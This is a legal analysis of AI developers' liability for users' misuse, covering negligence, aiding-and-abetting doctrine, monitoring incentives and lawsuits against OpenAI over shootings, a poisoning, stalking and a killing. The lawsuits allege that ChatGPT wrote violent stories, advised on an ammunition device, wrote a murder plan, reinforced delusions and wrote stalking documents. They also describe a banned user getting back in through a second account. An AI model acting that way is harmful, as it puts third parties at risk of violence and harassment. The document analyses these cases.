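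Ramakrishnan's argument about bankruptcy applies to the most serious kinds of misuse. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so beyond that point a larger disaster costs it nothing extra. He imagines a developer worth $5 billion that faces a possible $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns show what each programme would cost the company and society, in millions of dollars.

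| Safety programme | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Expected cost to the company under strict liability | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 10 + 50 = 60 | 10 + 2,000 = 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 50 + 25 = 75 | 50 + 1,000 = 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 200 + 5 = 205 | 200 + 200 = 400 |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive programme, but under strict liability a purely self-interested company would choose the basic one. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes enough care pays no damages. If a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable, the company would spend $50 million on it to avoid a total expected cost of $60 million.

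Ramakrishnan's figures suggest that negligence gives the company too little incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, although he concludes that it gives a significant incentive to adopt either of the better programmes. If courts accepted nothing less than the comprehensive programme, the company would have to spend $200 million to avoid an expected cost of $60 million, so it would do better to keep the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. Negligence therefore improves on strict liability only to a limited extent here, which supports his view that AI also needs regulation in advance.

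Choi prefers negligence for a different reason. He thinks strict liability and product liability both direct attention to the technology and away from the people who design, test and maintain it. Focusing on those people has a clear advantage in misuse cases, because a court could ask who at the provider saw an alarm, what they did about it, and why the company chose to keep its records for only 30 days.

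Ramakrishnan would also make negligence easier to prove when a model clearly malfunctions, by letting a jury infer carelessness from the malfunction alone. This would not help victims of ordinary misuse, because a correct translation isn't a malfunction, and they would still need evidence about the provider's conduct. He suggests that a developer should not be immune if it neglected readily available monitoring that would have detected strong signs of danger. His example is a suicidal user. The same reasoning could apply to the scammers who had ChatGPT write reports with a "kill" value for each target, but it would not cover a fraudster whose requests showed no such signs.

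### The new European rules

The European Union applies a form of strict liability to defective products. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness.

Several of its provisions would help victims of misuse. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, and a manufacturer can't reduce its liability because a third party's act contributed to the damage. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove and the victim has shown that a defect is likely.

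The victim still has to show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, which is difficult when it did what it was designed to do. The directive's preamble counts some misuse as foreseeable use, but its examples are inattentive machine operators and children, not criminals.

The directive also limits claims to cases of death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or damage to private property or data. A stalking victim with a diagnosed anxiety disorder could therefore bring a claim if she could identify a defect. The directive does not cover purely financial loss, so a dentist in Lisbon who paid for software that did not exist would have no claim under it.

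## Knowing assistance: when selling a lawful product becomes taking part

A victim has a different claim if she can show that the provider knew about the fraud and kept helping. Fraud is a deliberate wrong, and courts compensate its victims for lost money despite the rule against claims for purely financial loss. Anyone who aided the fraud can owe the dentist the same $2,000 as the fraudster, but she has to prove what the provider knew or intended. American judges have disagreed for more than eighty years about how much a seller must know to be liable.

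### Sugar and morphine

In 1937 and 1938, bootleggers ran 22 illegal stills around Utica, New York. Prosecutors charged the distillers with conspiracy, along with merchants who had supplied sugar, yeast and cans. According to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Falcone* (1940), a wholesale grocer named Alberico bought over half a million pounds of sugar in the first three months of 1937. His trade dropped to very little after officials raided the stills in April, and rose again when distilling resumed in September. He once refused a distiller credit because "your business is too risky".

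Learned Hand, who also decided *The T.J. Hooper*, assumed that the merchants knew where their goods were going and still reversed their convictions. In his view, a merchant who makes a normally lawful sale doesn't join the buyer's crime merely by knowing about it, but must make the venture his own. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the result in *United States v. Falcone* (1940) on a narrower ground. The distillers had conspired with one another, but the evidence didn't show that the merchants knew of the conspiracy. Prosecutors had not charged the merchants with aiding the distilling itself, so the Court didn't decide whether knowing sales could count as aiding it.

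Three years later, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a seller's conviction for conspiracy. Direct Sales, a mail-order drug wholesaler in Buffalo, sold morphine to John Tate, a doctor in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. Tate, who supplied addicts and dealers, bought 79,000 tablets of twice that strength between November 1937 and January 1940, or more than 170 times the normal rate.

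In 1936 the federal Bureau of Narcotics also warned Direct Sales that convicted doctors had been using the company as a source. Direct Sales stopped listing lots of 5,000 tablets but kept offering lots of 500 and 1,000 at attractive discounts. When Tate put 1,100 tablets on one order form, the company sent 1,000, advised him to reorder the rest on a separate form, and attached a red sticker encouraging him to use the discounts. When the Bureau later suggested ending the discounts, the company built them into its basic price.

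The Court explained the different outcomes partly by the difference between the goods. Anyone may buy sugar, so a large order is at most suspicious. Because morphine was restricted by law and had a small lawful market, a large order could prove that the seller knew of the illegal use. Knowledge alone did not establish intent, which the Court inferred from the way Direct Sales encouraged Tate's purchases and profited from them. In a footnote, the Court allowed that a seller might keep supplying a known criminal without joining a conspiracy if it did nothing to stimulate the sales.

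Translation is much more like sugar than morphine, because nobody can say how many translations a dental software firm should need. A restricted model such as Mythos is closer to morphine, although its developer, rather than Congress, imposed the restrictions. The Court also rejected Direct Sales's argument that it had done its duty by collecting a signed official form for each order. A provider would be making much the same argument if it relied on a customer's promise to obey its usage policy while knowing the promise was false.

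### The separate rules for copyright

The Supreme Court has developed rules for products that people use to copy music and films. These rules don't govern fraud, but a provider's lawyers would probably cite them.

In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), two film studios sued Sony because customers were using its Betamax, an early home video recorder, to record television programmes. The Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. It found that many owners recorded programmes only to watch them later, which it considered lawful, and held that a company could sell a machine with substantial lawful uses without being liable for customers who broke the law.

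That rule did not protect two companies that had sought users who would infringe copyright. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005), the defendants, Grokster and StreamCast, gave away file-sharing software and made money from advertising. The opinion, reproduced by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, cites a study by the studios' statistician in which nearly 90% of the files on one network were copyrighted. StreamCast had drafted an advertisement suggesting that Napster, an older file-sharing service, might soon charge or close, and asking, "What will you do to get around it?" It also blocked the internet addresses of organisations it suspected of monitoring its network for infringement.

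The U.S. Supreme Court held that a company that distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement is liable for the infringement that follows. It added that neither knowledge of illegal use nor ordinary technical support would be enough by itself to make the company liable.

Sony's music business was among the plaintiffs in *Cox v. Sony*, decided in March 2026. Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, received 163,148 notices over roughly two years from a company working for the record labels. Each notice identified an internet address from which someone had apparently shared music illegally. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, and it could end a subscriber's service after 13 notices. Sony pointed out that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox answered that its warnings and suspensions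 had ended 98% of the infringement identified. The jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

All nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Cox. The seven-justice majority held that a service provider is liable for a customer's infringement only if it intended people to use the service that way. A copyright owner can prove this only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement, as Grokster did, or that the service was tailored to infringement and had no substantial lawful use. Continuing to serve known infringers is not enough. Ochoa (2026) observes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seems to have rejected a test that appeals courts had used for over fifty years, under which a company was liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it.

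### Aiding and abetting in general

The dentist would rely on the broader law of aiding and abetting. The leading recent case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a federal statute that lets victims claim damages from anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to an act of international terrorism. The family said the companies knew Islamic State was recruiting and raising money on their platforms and had done too little to stop it.

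Congress had told courts to follow a 1983 decision about a burglar's partner, *Halberstam v. Welch*. Linda Hamilton lived with Bernard Welch for five years, while he went out most evenings and came home with jewellery and antiques. She did his bookkeeping and had his buyers make their cheques out to her. During one burglary, Welch killed a homeowner. Hamilton wasn't there, and nobody alleged that she knew about the killing, but the court held her liable for it. Her bookkeeping was ordinary work, but it helped Welch profit from every burglary, and violence was a foreseeable risk of burglary.

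From this case and older ones, the Supreme Court concluded that a defendant is liable for assisting a wrong only if it consciously and culpably took part in order to help the wrong succeed. Judges require strong evidence that the defendant meant to assist when the help was slight or routine, and less when it was direct and unusual.

The Court ruled unanimously against the family. The companies had treated Islamic State like their other users and seemed to transmit most content without inspecting it, and nobody alleged that the gunman had used their platforms. The family had also identified no legal duty to cut off customers discovered to be using a service for crime. The Court left open whether such a duty might exist elsewhere. It also accepted, citing *Direct Sales*, that a supplier might be liable for providing routine services in an unusual way or for selling dangerous goods. According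 to the law firm Akerman, Justice Jackson wrote separately that she understood the decision to be narrow.

Two years later, in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico*, the Court applied similar reasoning to guns. Mexico accused seven American manufacturers of aiding dealers whose guns reached drug cartels. Federal law protects gun companies from most suits over criminals' use of their products. Mexico tried to use an exception, described by the Congressional Research Service, by alleging that the companies had aided illegal trafficking. The Court unanimously rejected the claim. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reports Justice Kagan's reasoning that a manufacturer doesn't become the accomplice of independent dealers just because it hasn't forced them to obey the law. The manufacturers sold through middlemen, and Mexico had not alleged that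 they treated lawbreakers differently from anyone else.

Justice Sotomayor applied these principles to Cox in a separate opinion that Justice Jackson joined. She thought the majority was wrong to rule out ordinary aiding and abetting in copyright cases, and she accepted that a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. For example, someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody, may have aided the shooting even without wanting it to happen. But each notice Cox received identified only the connection an infringer had used. Cox couldn't tell who in a house, a college or a café was responsible, and Sotomayor concluded that this "informational gap" defeated the claim. According to the law firm MSK's summary, the record companies had shown at most that Cox was "indifferent".

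Some lawyers think knowledge should be enough. In the Cox case, Boyden (2025) argued in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Prof. Bruce E. Boyden in Support of Respondents* that knowledge is the mental state required for civil aiding and abetting. The Court did not adopt his view for copyright, but most fraud claims arise under state law, and state courts can set their own rule. In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), a California appeals court said that a bank's ordinary transactions can count as substantial assistance if the bank actually knows they are helping a customer commit a specific wrong, but that knowing an account looks suspicious is not enough.

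### Neutral acts in German law

German lawyers call the same problem one of neutral acts (*neutrale Handlungen*), meaning everyday or professional conduct that happens to help a criminal. Section 27 of the German Criminal Code punishes anyone who intentionally assists another person's intentional crime. German courts normally treat a helper as acting intentionally if he thinks a crime is possible and accepts it. Without some limit, a shopkeeper who sold a screwdriver to a suspicious-looking customer could become an accomplice to burglary.

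For the Federal Court of Justice, whether everyday help is criminal depends on what the helper knows. A leading decision from 2000 concerned bank staff who helped customers move money abroad anonymously to evade tax. If a customer's conduct is aimed solely at committing a crime and the helper knows this, the help loses its everyday character and counts as criminal assistance. If the helper only thinks the customer might misuse the help, it normally doesn't count, unless the helper recognised so high a risk that he in effect chose to support someone evidently inclined to crime.

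The court drew on the criminal law scholar Claus Roxin, who considered whether the help had any value to the customer apart from the crime. On this approach, a firm that delivers raw materials to a factory isn't an accomplice to the factory's illegal pollution, because the materials also serve lawful production. Other scholars have argued that business conduct needs no special rule because the ordinary requirements of assistance and intent are enough.

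The German test is stricter on sellers than *Direct Sales* in one respect, because it doesn't require a seller who knows the customer's sole purpose to have encouraged the purchases as well. But German criminal law punishes individuals, so prosecutors would have to charge particular employees. A victim can also rely on knowing assistance in a civil claim, since section 830 of the Civil Code makes an accomplice share responsibility for the damage.

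### Three versions of the dental fraud

How these rules would apply to the fraudster who translates sales emails depends mostly on what the provider knew when it supplied the translation.

| What the provider knows | American claim for aiding the fraud | German criminal assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Some of its users commit fraud | Almost certainly fails | No |
| Its monitor has flagged this account | Probably fails | Normally no, unless staff recognised a very high risk |
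| Staff have confirmed the fraud and keep serving the account | Could succeed, most easily where state law requires only knowledge | Probably yes, if the translations serve only the fraud |

Every large provider knows that some of its users commit fraud. *Taamneh* makes a claim based on this general knowledge very hard to win. The copyright cases lead to the same result by analogy, because a general-purpose model has substantial lawful uses. The result might change if a company advertised its model as a tool for scams or gave scammers special help.

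How much a flag proves depends on how reliable it is. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million accounts, most flagged customers were honest, even among those still flagged after a closer automatic review, so neither the first flag nor the review gives the provider anything like the certainty in Sotomayor's example of the gun. It's also unclear whether a company knows something that its software has recorded but no employee has read. Courts usually attribute to a company what its staff learn in the course of their work, and that approach doesn't easily cover a flag nobody has read.

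Once staff have confirmed the fraud, the provider is in a weaker legal position than Cox was. It knows which account is responsible and often what the user is doing with it. It also contributes more directly to the crime than an internet provider does, because its model writes the words that deceive the victim. The social media companies in *Taamneh* mostly passed on what others had written. A California court following *Casey* could well find that the provider aided the fraud, though a court that followed *Taamneh* closely might still want evidence that the provider meant the fraud to succeed. If a salesperson who had read the investigators' report offered the fraudster a volume discount, the case would start to resemble *Direct Sales*.

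Even when a provider's staff confirm a fraud, this helps only some victims' claims. If the dentist paid in March and staff confirmed the fraud in April, the provider didn't know about it when it translated the email she received, so her claim would probably fail. A dentist who received a similar email in May would have a stronger claim. A short delay before closing the account doesn't necessarily mean that the provider has joined the fraud. Staff may need a few days to find related accounts, or the police may have asked them not to alert the suspect.

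### The incentive not to look

If liability depends on knowledge, a provider might prefer not to acquire any. Let $M$ be the cost of monitoring and $D$ the damages a court might award. Let $q_{\text{blind}}$ be the chance of having to pay if the provider doesn't monitor, and $q_{\text{look}}$ the chance if it does. A company that cared only about its legal costs would monitor if

$$M < (q_{\text{blind}} - q_{\text{look}}) \times D$$

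If only actual knowledge can make the company liable, $q_{\text{blind}}$ is zero. The right-hand side is then never positive, so monitoring never saves the company money. With damages of $100 million and monitoring costs of $4 million, the company would monitor only if doing so cut its chance of having to pay damages by more than four percentage points.

A provider takes little legal risk by looking for misuse if it quickly closes the accounts of confirmed fraudsters, because it then stops helping them. Unresolved alarms are riskier, because a later victim's lawyer could cite any that proved correct without mentioning the far more numerous false ones. The provider's lawyers would surely bring up the false alarms in response.

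Online services once faced this problem. In 1991 a federal court treated CompuServe, which didn't review its users' posts, much like a bookshop that doesn't know it stocks a libellous book. In 1995 a New York court treated its rival Prodigy, which screened posts, as a publisher that could be liable for them, so Prodigy would have been safer if it had screened nothing. Congress overrode the Prodigy ruling by statute the following year.

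The Cox decision bases a provider's liability for copyright infringement on intent, so knowledge alone no longer makes it liable and it has less reason to avoid looking for infringement. But the decision also removes most of the legal pressure to act on what a provider finds. Congress had tried to create such pressure in 1998 by protecting internet providers that adopted a policy of cutting off repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. Sotomayor objected that providers no longer need this protection, and that the company is now free to abandon its system of warnings.

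AI providers' published cases show that they do look for misuse, so fear that knowing about it could make them liable can't be their only consideration. Besides avoiding damages, they have other reasons to remove fraudsters, including their reputation and the cost of abuse to their business. Those reasons may be weaker when the offender pays well and the victims are unlikely to trace the harm back to the provider.

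### Wilful blindness and negligence

One reply is that courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The Supreme Court did so in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case in which a company copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer whether its product infringed any patents, without telling him it was a copy. Under the Court's test, the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

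The doctrine would apply to a provider that received several serious warnings about a large customer and then told its staff not to open that customer's file. It is harder to apply to a provider that never built a monitor. Suppose the provider knows that 1,000 of its 10 million accounts belong to fraudsters. The chance that any particular account is one of them is 0.01%, far below the high probability the doctrine requires. Failing to search also may not count as a deliberate step to avoid the truth, especially if the provider has another reason, such as a promise to a hospital that it won't store patients' data. In an earlier copyright case, *In re Aimster* (2003), an appeals court counted a file-sharing service's encryption against it, but that service had also shown its users how to share copyrighted music.

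Wilful blindness only substitutes for knowledge. In copyright after *Cox*, and perhaps wherever courts follow *Taamneh*, knowing about a customer's wrongdoing isn't enough for liability, so deliberately avoiding that knowledge can't be enough either.

Negligence law gives a better answer because a provider can't excuse itself by saying that it never looked. A similar excuse failed for the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper*, whose crews hadn't heard the forecast. In the formula, negligence law raises $q_{\text{blind}}$ above zero. It can also raise $q_{\text{look}}$, since a provider's own records may help prove that the provider was careless.

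But negligence is more useful to a woman whose stalker injures her than to the dentist, who has lost only money. To recover that money by proving that the provider aided the fraud, the dentist needs evidence that the provider knew about it, and a provider that never looked won't have any.

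## Lawsuits by people harmed by another person's use of a chatbot

Several people have sued OpenAI over harm that someone else did after using ChatGPT. They include survivors of two shootings, relatives of people who died, a stalking victim, and a man who says his wife tried to kill him. None of these suits concerns ordinary fraud, probably because negligence law rarely compensates people who have lost only money. A fraud victim would also face the same difficulty as these plaintiffs, because any warning signs would have been in someone else's conversations. The plaintiffs' claims about the conversations in their cases are still unproven.

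### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), the survivors say that an automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that a safety team recommended telling the police, and that the company's leaders overruled the team and only closed the account. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, disputed part of this, calling it "absolutely false" that Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, took part in the decision. The company says its reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for contacting the police, according to EconoTimes'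 *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for the Tumbler Ridge shooter, according to Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026). A thriller writer might ask for the same thing, but her other requests are harder to explain innocently. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) cites a magazine report that the chatbot advised her on improving an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer.

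She got round the ban by opening a second account. OpenAI said it found that account only after the attack, according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026). One family argues that the ban was careless because anyone could get round it by following OpenAI's own published guidance. This complaint may be easier to prove than the one about the police, because OpenAI had already decided that she should not use ChatGPT and then failed to recognise her when she returned. Nobody knows what officers would have done with a report eight months before the attack.

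Seven families sued OpenAI in April over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (OPB, 2026) reported 30 more complaints in September from people who were at the school. The victims accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attack. British Columbia's government has also sued, and its attorney general complained that OpenAI would not share the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

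In September, OpenAI asked the California court to dismiss the victims' suits. It argued that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are, and that they raise questions about the province's policing, mental health care, gun laws and schools, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). The argument has some force, but the province weakened it a few days later by suing in California itself.

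OpenAI also denies that it had any duty to warn the police. In support, it says ChatGPT refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report on the unsealed filing, adds that the attacker complained about the newer models, said she would switch to other AI tools, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%.

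The refusals could help either side. They suggest that the safeguards often worked, but they also left a long record of refused requests, which makes it harder to argue that there were no warning signs. The number of refusals doesn't show what she asked for each time or how many similar requests the model answered.

On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep the chat logs sealed. She allowed only narrow redactions, including for advice about weapons, and ordered the rest released on 8 December. Her ruling did not decide whether OpenAI owed the victims anything.

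### Florida State University

In April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University (FSU) and wounded several others. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, sued OpenAI and the accused student, Phoenix Ikner, in May 2026. Her claims against OpenAI include negligence, defective design and failure to warn.

Joshi's *Complaint* (2026), which draws on chat logs that Florida police obtained, alleges that Ikner had hundreds of conversations with ChatGPT over several months. He asked for help with homework, exercise and dating, and said he was lonely and depressed. He also discussed extremist politics and earlier school shootings. ChatGPT identified guns from photographs he uploaded and explained how to use them. He asked when the student union was busiest. On the day of the attack, he asked how the country would react to a shooting at FSU and what would happen to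 the shooter.

Joshi argues that these conversations, "cumulatively, would have led any thinking human" to see that he was planning violence. Taken separately, some of the questions could be innocent. A student might ask when the union is busy to avoid the lunch queue, and a new gun owner might ask how a safety catch works. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) reads the questions this way, describing the answers as neutral information and the questions as not obviously murderous. That reading is fair to many of the individual questions but less convincing for the whole series, particularly when the questions from the final day are included.

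But the series looks clearer in hindsight than it would have at the time. Joshi's lawyers picked the relevant conversations out of hundreds, knowing that an attack had followed. Joshi does not claim that any employee read them before the attack, and complains that the system never sent them to one. The shooting began just before noon, so a reviewer who relied on that day's questions would have had at most a few hours to act.

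A second plaintiff, Elizabeth Mall, was a bystander injured by the gunfire. Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) focuses on ChatGPT's memory, a feature that is on by default and carries details from one conversation to the next. Joshi also mentions this feature, because ChatGPT recalled that Ikner had recently become a Christian. Both can argue that if OpenAI can connect conversations to personalize its answers, it could also connect them to look for danger. This is a good answer to any claim that the task is technically impossible, but it doesn't show that OpenAI could do it accurately, since remembering a user's religion is much easier than judging his intentions.

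Mall's claim that Ikner could not have carried out the attack without ChatGPT is weaker. According to Joshi, Ikner got the guns from his stepmother, and he already knew the campus.

OpenAI says that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has also said publicly that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources, as Fortune (2026) reported when Joshi sued. The court appears not to have ruled yet on OpenAI's request to dismiss her case. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation, and in June the state filed its own civil suit accusing OpenAI of aiding and abetting mass shooters, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*.

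### Gates v. OpenAI and two other cases

James Gates, of North Carolina, survived an alleged poisoning in 2025. In November 2026 he sued OpenAI and Altman on nine grounds, according to Hindustan Times' *'She didn't act alone'* (2026). He says ChatGPT fed his wife's delusions that he was abusive and would leave her with nothing in a divorce. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports his claim that it also wrote her a "personalized plan" for killing him and getting away with it. It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI saw the conversations, and no court has yet considered the company's defence.

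The case will depend largely on how she asked her questions. If she openly asked for a murder plan, the danger was clear from her messages and the model should have refused, so the case would be about a failed safeguard. If she asked separately about divorce, money and medicines, the case would be more like the FSU case.

The stalking suit most closely resembles the misuse of an ordinary feature. A woman suing as Jane Doe says that ChatGPT wrote documents for a man who used them against her. She reported him to OpenAI, which replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" but, she says, did nothing further. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* lists her claims as negligence, design defect, failure to warn and unfair competition. Police later arrested the man, and prosecutors charged him with communicating bomb threats and assault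 with a deadly weapon. Chatbots routinely write documents, and a reviewer might have found nothing wrong with these, but after her complaint OpenAI no longer had to infer the danger from the text.

In the remaining case, the estate of a Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025 after her son killed her and himself. The estate alleges that ChatGPT endorsed his beliefs that she was watching him and had tried to poison him. According to Fortune (2025), the conversations made public by then contained no specific discussion of killing her. The estate said OpenAI had declined to provide the full history. A reader of the public conversations could have seen that the son was unwell without being able to tell that he was about to kill someone.

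### The therapist's duty to warn

When OpenAI denies a duty to warn in the Tumbler Ridge case, it compares itself with a psychotherapist "whose patient makes a serious threat against a readily identifiable person", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The comparison comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision.

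In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They held him briefly, decided he was rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then ordered that nobody take further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

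The court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect a potential victim if he concludes, or by the standards of his profession should conclude, that a patient is seriously dangerous to that person. Depending on the circumstances, he might have to warn the victim, tell the police or take other steps. The duty came from his special relationship with the patient. The campus police had also known of the threat, but the court rejected the claim against them because they had no such relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff.

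California later narrowed the rule. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had said that he would kill a child in his neighbourhood if released, and he did so within a day of his release. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the neighbourhood because he had not threatened any particular child. Under a state statute, therapists can now be liable for failing to protect someone only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. A Florida appeals court declined to adopt the *Tarasoff* duty in 1991, so *Tarasoff* is less useful to the FSU plaintiffs.

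A therapist is a poor comparison for a chatbot company in several respects. A therapist meets each patient and has professional standards for assessing risk. OpenAI has an enormous number of users, its employees never read most of their conversations, and nobody has established professional standards for reading them. If signing up for an account created a special relationship, the company would owe a duty to anyone its users might hurt.

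The gap is smaller in the Tumbler Ridge case, because staff examined the account and decided what to do about it. If the plaintiffs are right that the reviewers wanted to tell the police and their superiors refused, the case uncomfortably resembles *Tarasoff*. One argument against requiring therapists to warn is also weaker here. The dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* feared that patients would stop confiding in therapists, whose treatment depends on confidentiality. ChatGPT's users may value privacy just as much, but OpenAI already tells them that it may report threats.

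The plaintiffs' greater difficulty is showing that the user threatened an identifiable victim. OpenAI's wording closely follows the California statute, and a user who describes gun violence in general terms has not threatened a readily identifiable person. Unless the logs contain a specific target, *Thompson* helps OpenAI more than *Tarasoff* helps the victims. Gates and Doe have much stronger cases on this point because each was the subject of the conversations.

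The plaintiffs don't have to rely on *Tarasoff*, though. They say ChatGPT helped the attackers, whereas the psychologist in *Tarasoff* had not helped Poddar plan anything. If a court accepts this allegation, it could treat the complaint as a claim about OpenAI's own carelessness, as the judge did in the AirTag case, and would not need to find a special relationship.

The therapist's duty is almost irrelevant to fraud. A fraudster's list of dental practices identifies the intended victims, but the duty covers physical violence, not a $2,000 loss.

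### When a company contacts the police

OpenAI's reviewers can ban accounts. Under the policy that Mall quotes, the company may also refer a case to the police if reviewers find "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". At the time of that statement, it did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

The Stored Communications Act is the American law on when providers may disclose customers' messages. It allows but doesn't require a provider to give messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. If the Act doesn't apply, it doesn't prevent OpenAI from reporting threats.

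Requiring a threat to be imminent means fewer innocent people are reported to the police, but it works poorly for attacks planned slowly. Van Rootselaar attacked about eight months after the ban, so OpenAI's reviewers could have been right in June 2025 that no attack was imminent and still have missed a serious danger. If OpenAI reported any credible plan, however distant, it would also refer many more people who had written dark fiction or said something in anger. A mistaken visit from armed officers can do far more harm than a mistaken ban, particularly to someone who is already mentally ill.

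A report to the police doesn't guarantee protection either, as *Tarasoff* showed. They may lack grounds to act, or may let the person go. A company can also take steps without the police, such as making a ban harder to evade.

The policy does not cover most misuse of ordinary features. Fraud doesn't involve serious physical harm, and a stalker who asks for a well-written document may show no sign of planning any. OpenAI could still pass evidence of fraud to investigators, but this policy gives reviewers no reason to look for fraud.

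### The free-speech defence

In the FSU case, OpenAI has also invoked the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to punish speech, including through court-awarded damages. Joshi replied that the amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

OpenAI's argument is strongest against Joshi's objections to accurate answers. Truthful information about campus opening hours or past crimes is normally lawful to publish, even though a criminal may read it. American law generally protects even speech that advocates violence, unless the speaker intends to provoke imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. If companies had to pay whenever a true answer helped an attacker, they would have good reason to withhold such answers from everyone.

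Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to give Character.AI's chatbots First Amendment protection "at least for now", according to AP News' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* (2025). That suit concerned a teenage user's suicide. The ruling came early in the case and doesn't bind the judge hearing Joshi's.

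Even if ChatGPT's answers are speech, their legal protection has limits. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let relatives of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, whose instructions the murderer had followed. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that argument, that it intended criminals to use the book. OpenAI would not concede that about ChatGPT, so the precedent is of limited help to Joshi.

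The plaintiff's case is stronger when she complains about what the company failed to do. A duty to have someone review a worrying series of conversations, or to keep banned users out, wouldn't prohibit ChatGPT from giving any particular answer. A fraud victim could similarly largely avoid a free-speech defence by arguing that the provider ignored three complaints about the sender, rather than that the model should never have translated the email.

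### What each ruling could settle

The table ranks the cases by how visible the danger was to OpenAI, on the plaintiffs' version of events.

| | Signs of danger | What a win for the victims could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tumbler Ridge | Staff reviewed the account and banned it | A company must act with care once its staff have seen signs of violence | What it owes when nobody has looked |
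| 2. Stalking suit | The victim complained and OpenAI acknowledged it | A complaint can create a duty to act, even if the documents look ordinary | Victims who don't know which service the offender used |
| 3. Gates | The chats allegedly included a murder plan | A company can be liable for a harmful plan that its model wrote | Answers that break no rule |
| 4. FSU | Mostly in the combination of many chats | A company may have to consider a user's conversations together | Series with no violent or otherwise alarming subject |
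| 5. Connecticut killing | Delusions about the victim, but no known talk of killing her | Reinforcing a user's delusions can create liability to people around him | Offenders who are not deluded |

The order of the first two is debatable, because OpenAI's staff had examined the Tumbler Ridge account themselves, but Doe could tell the company exactly who was in danger.

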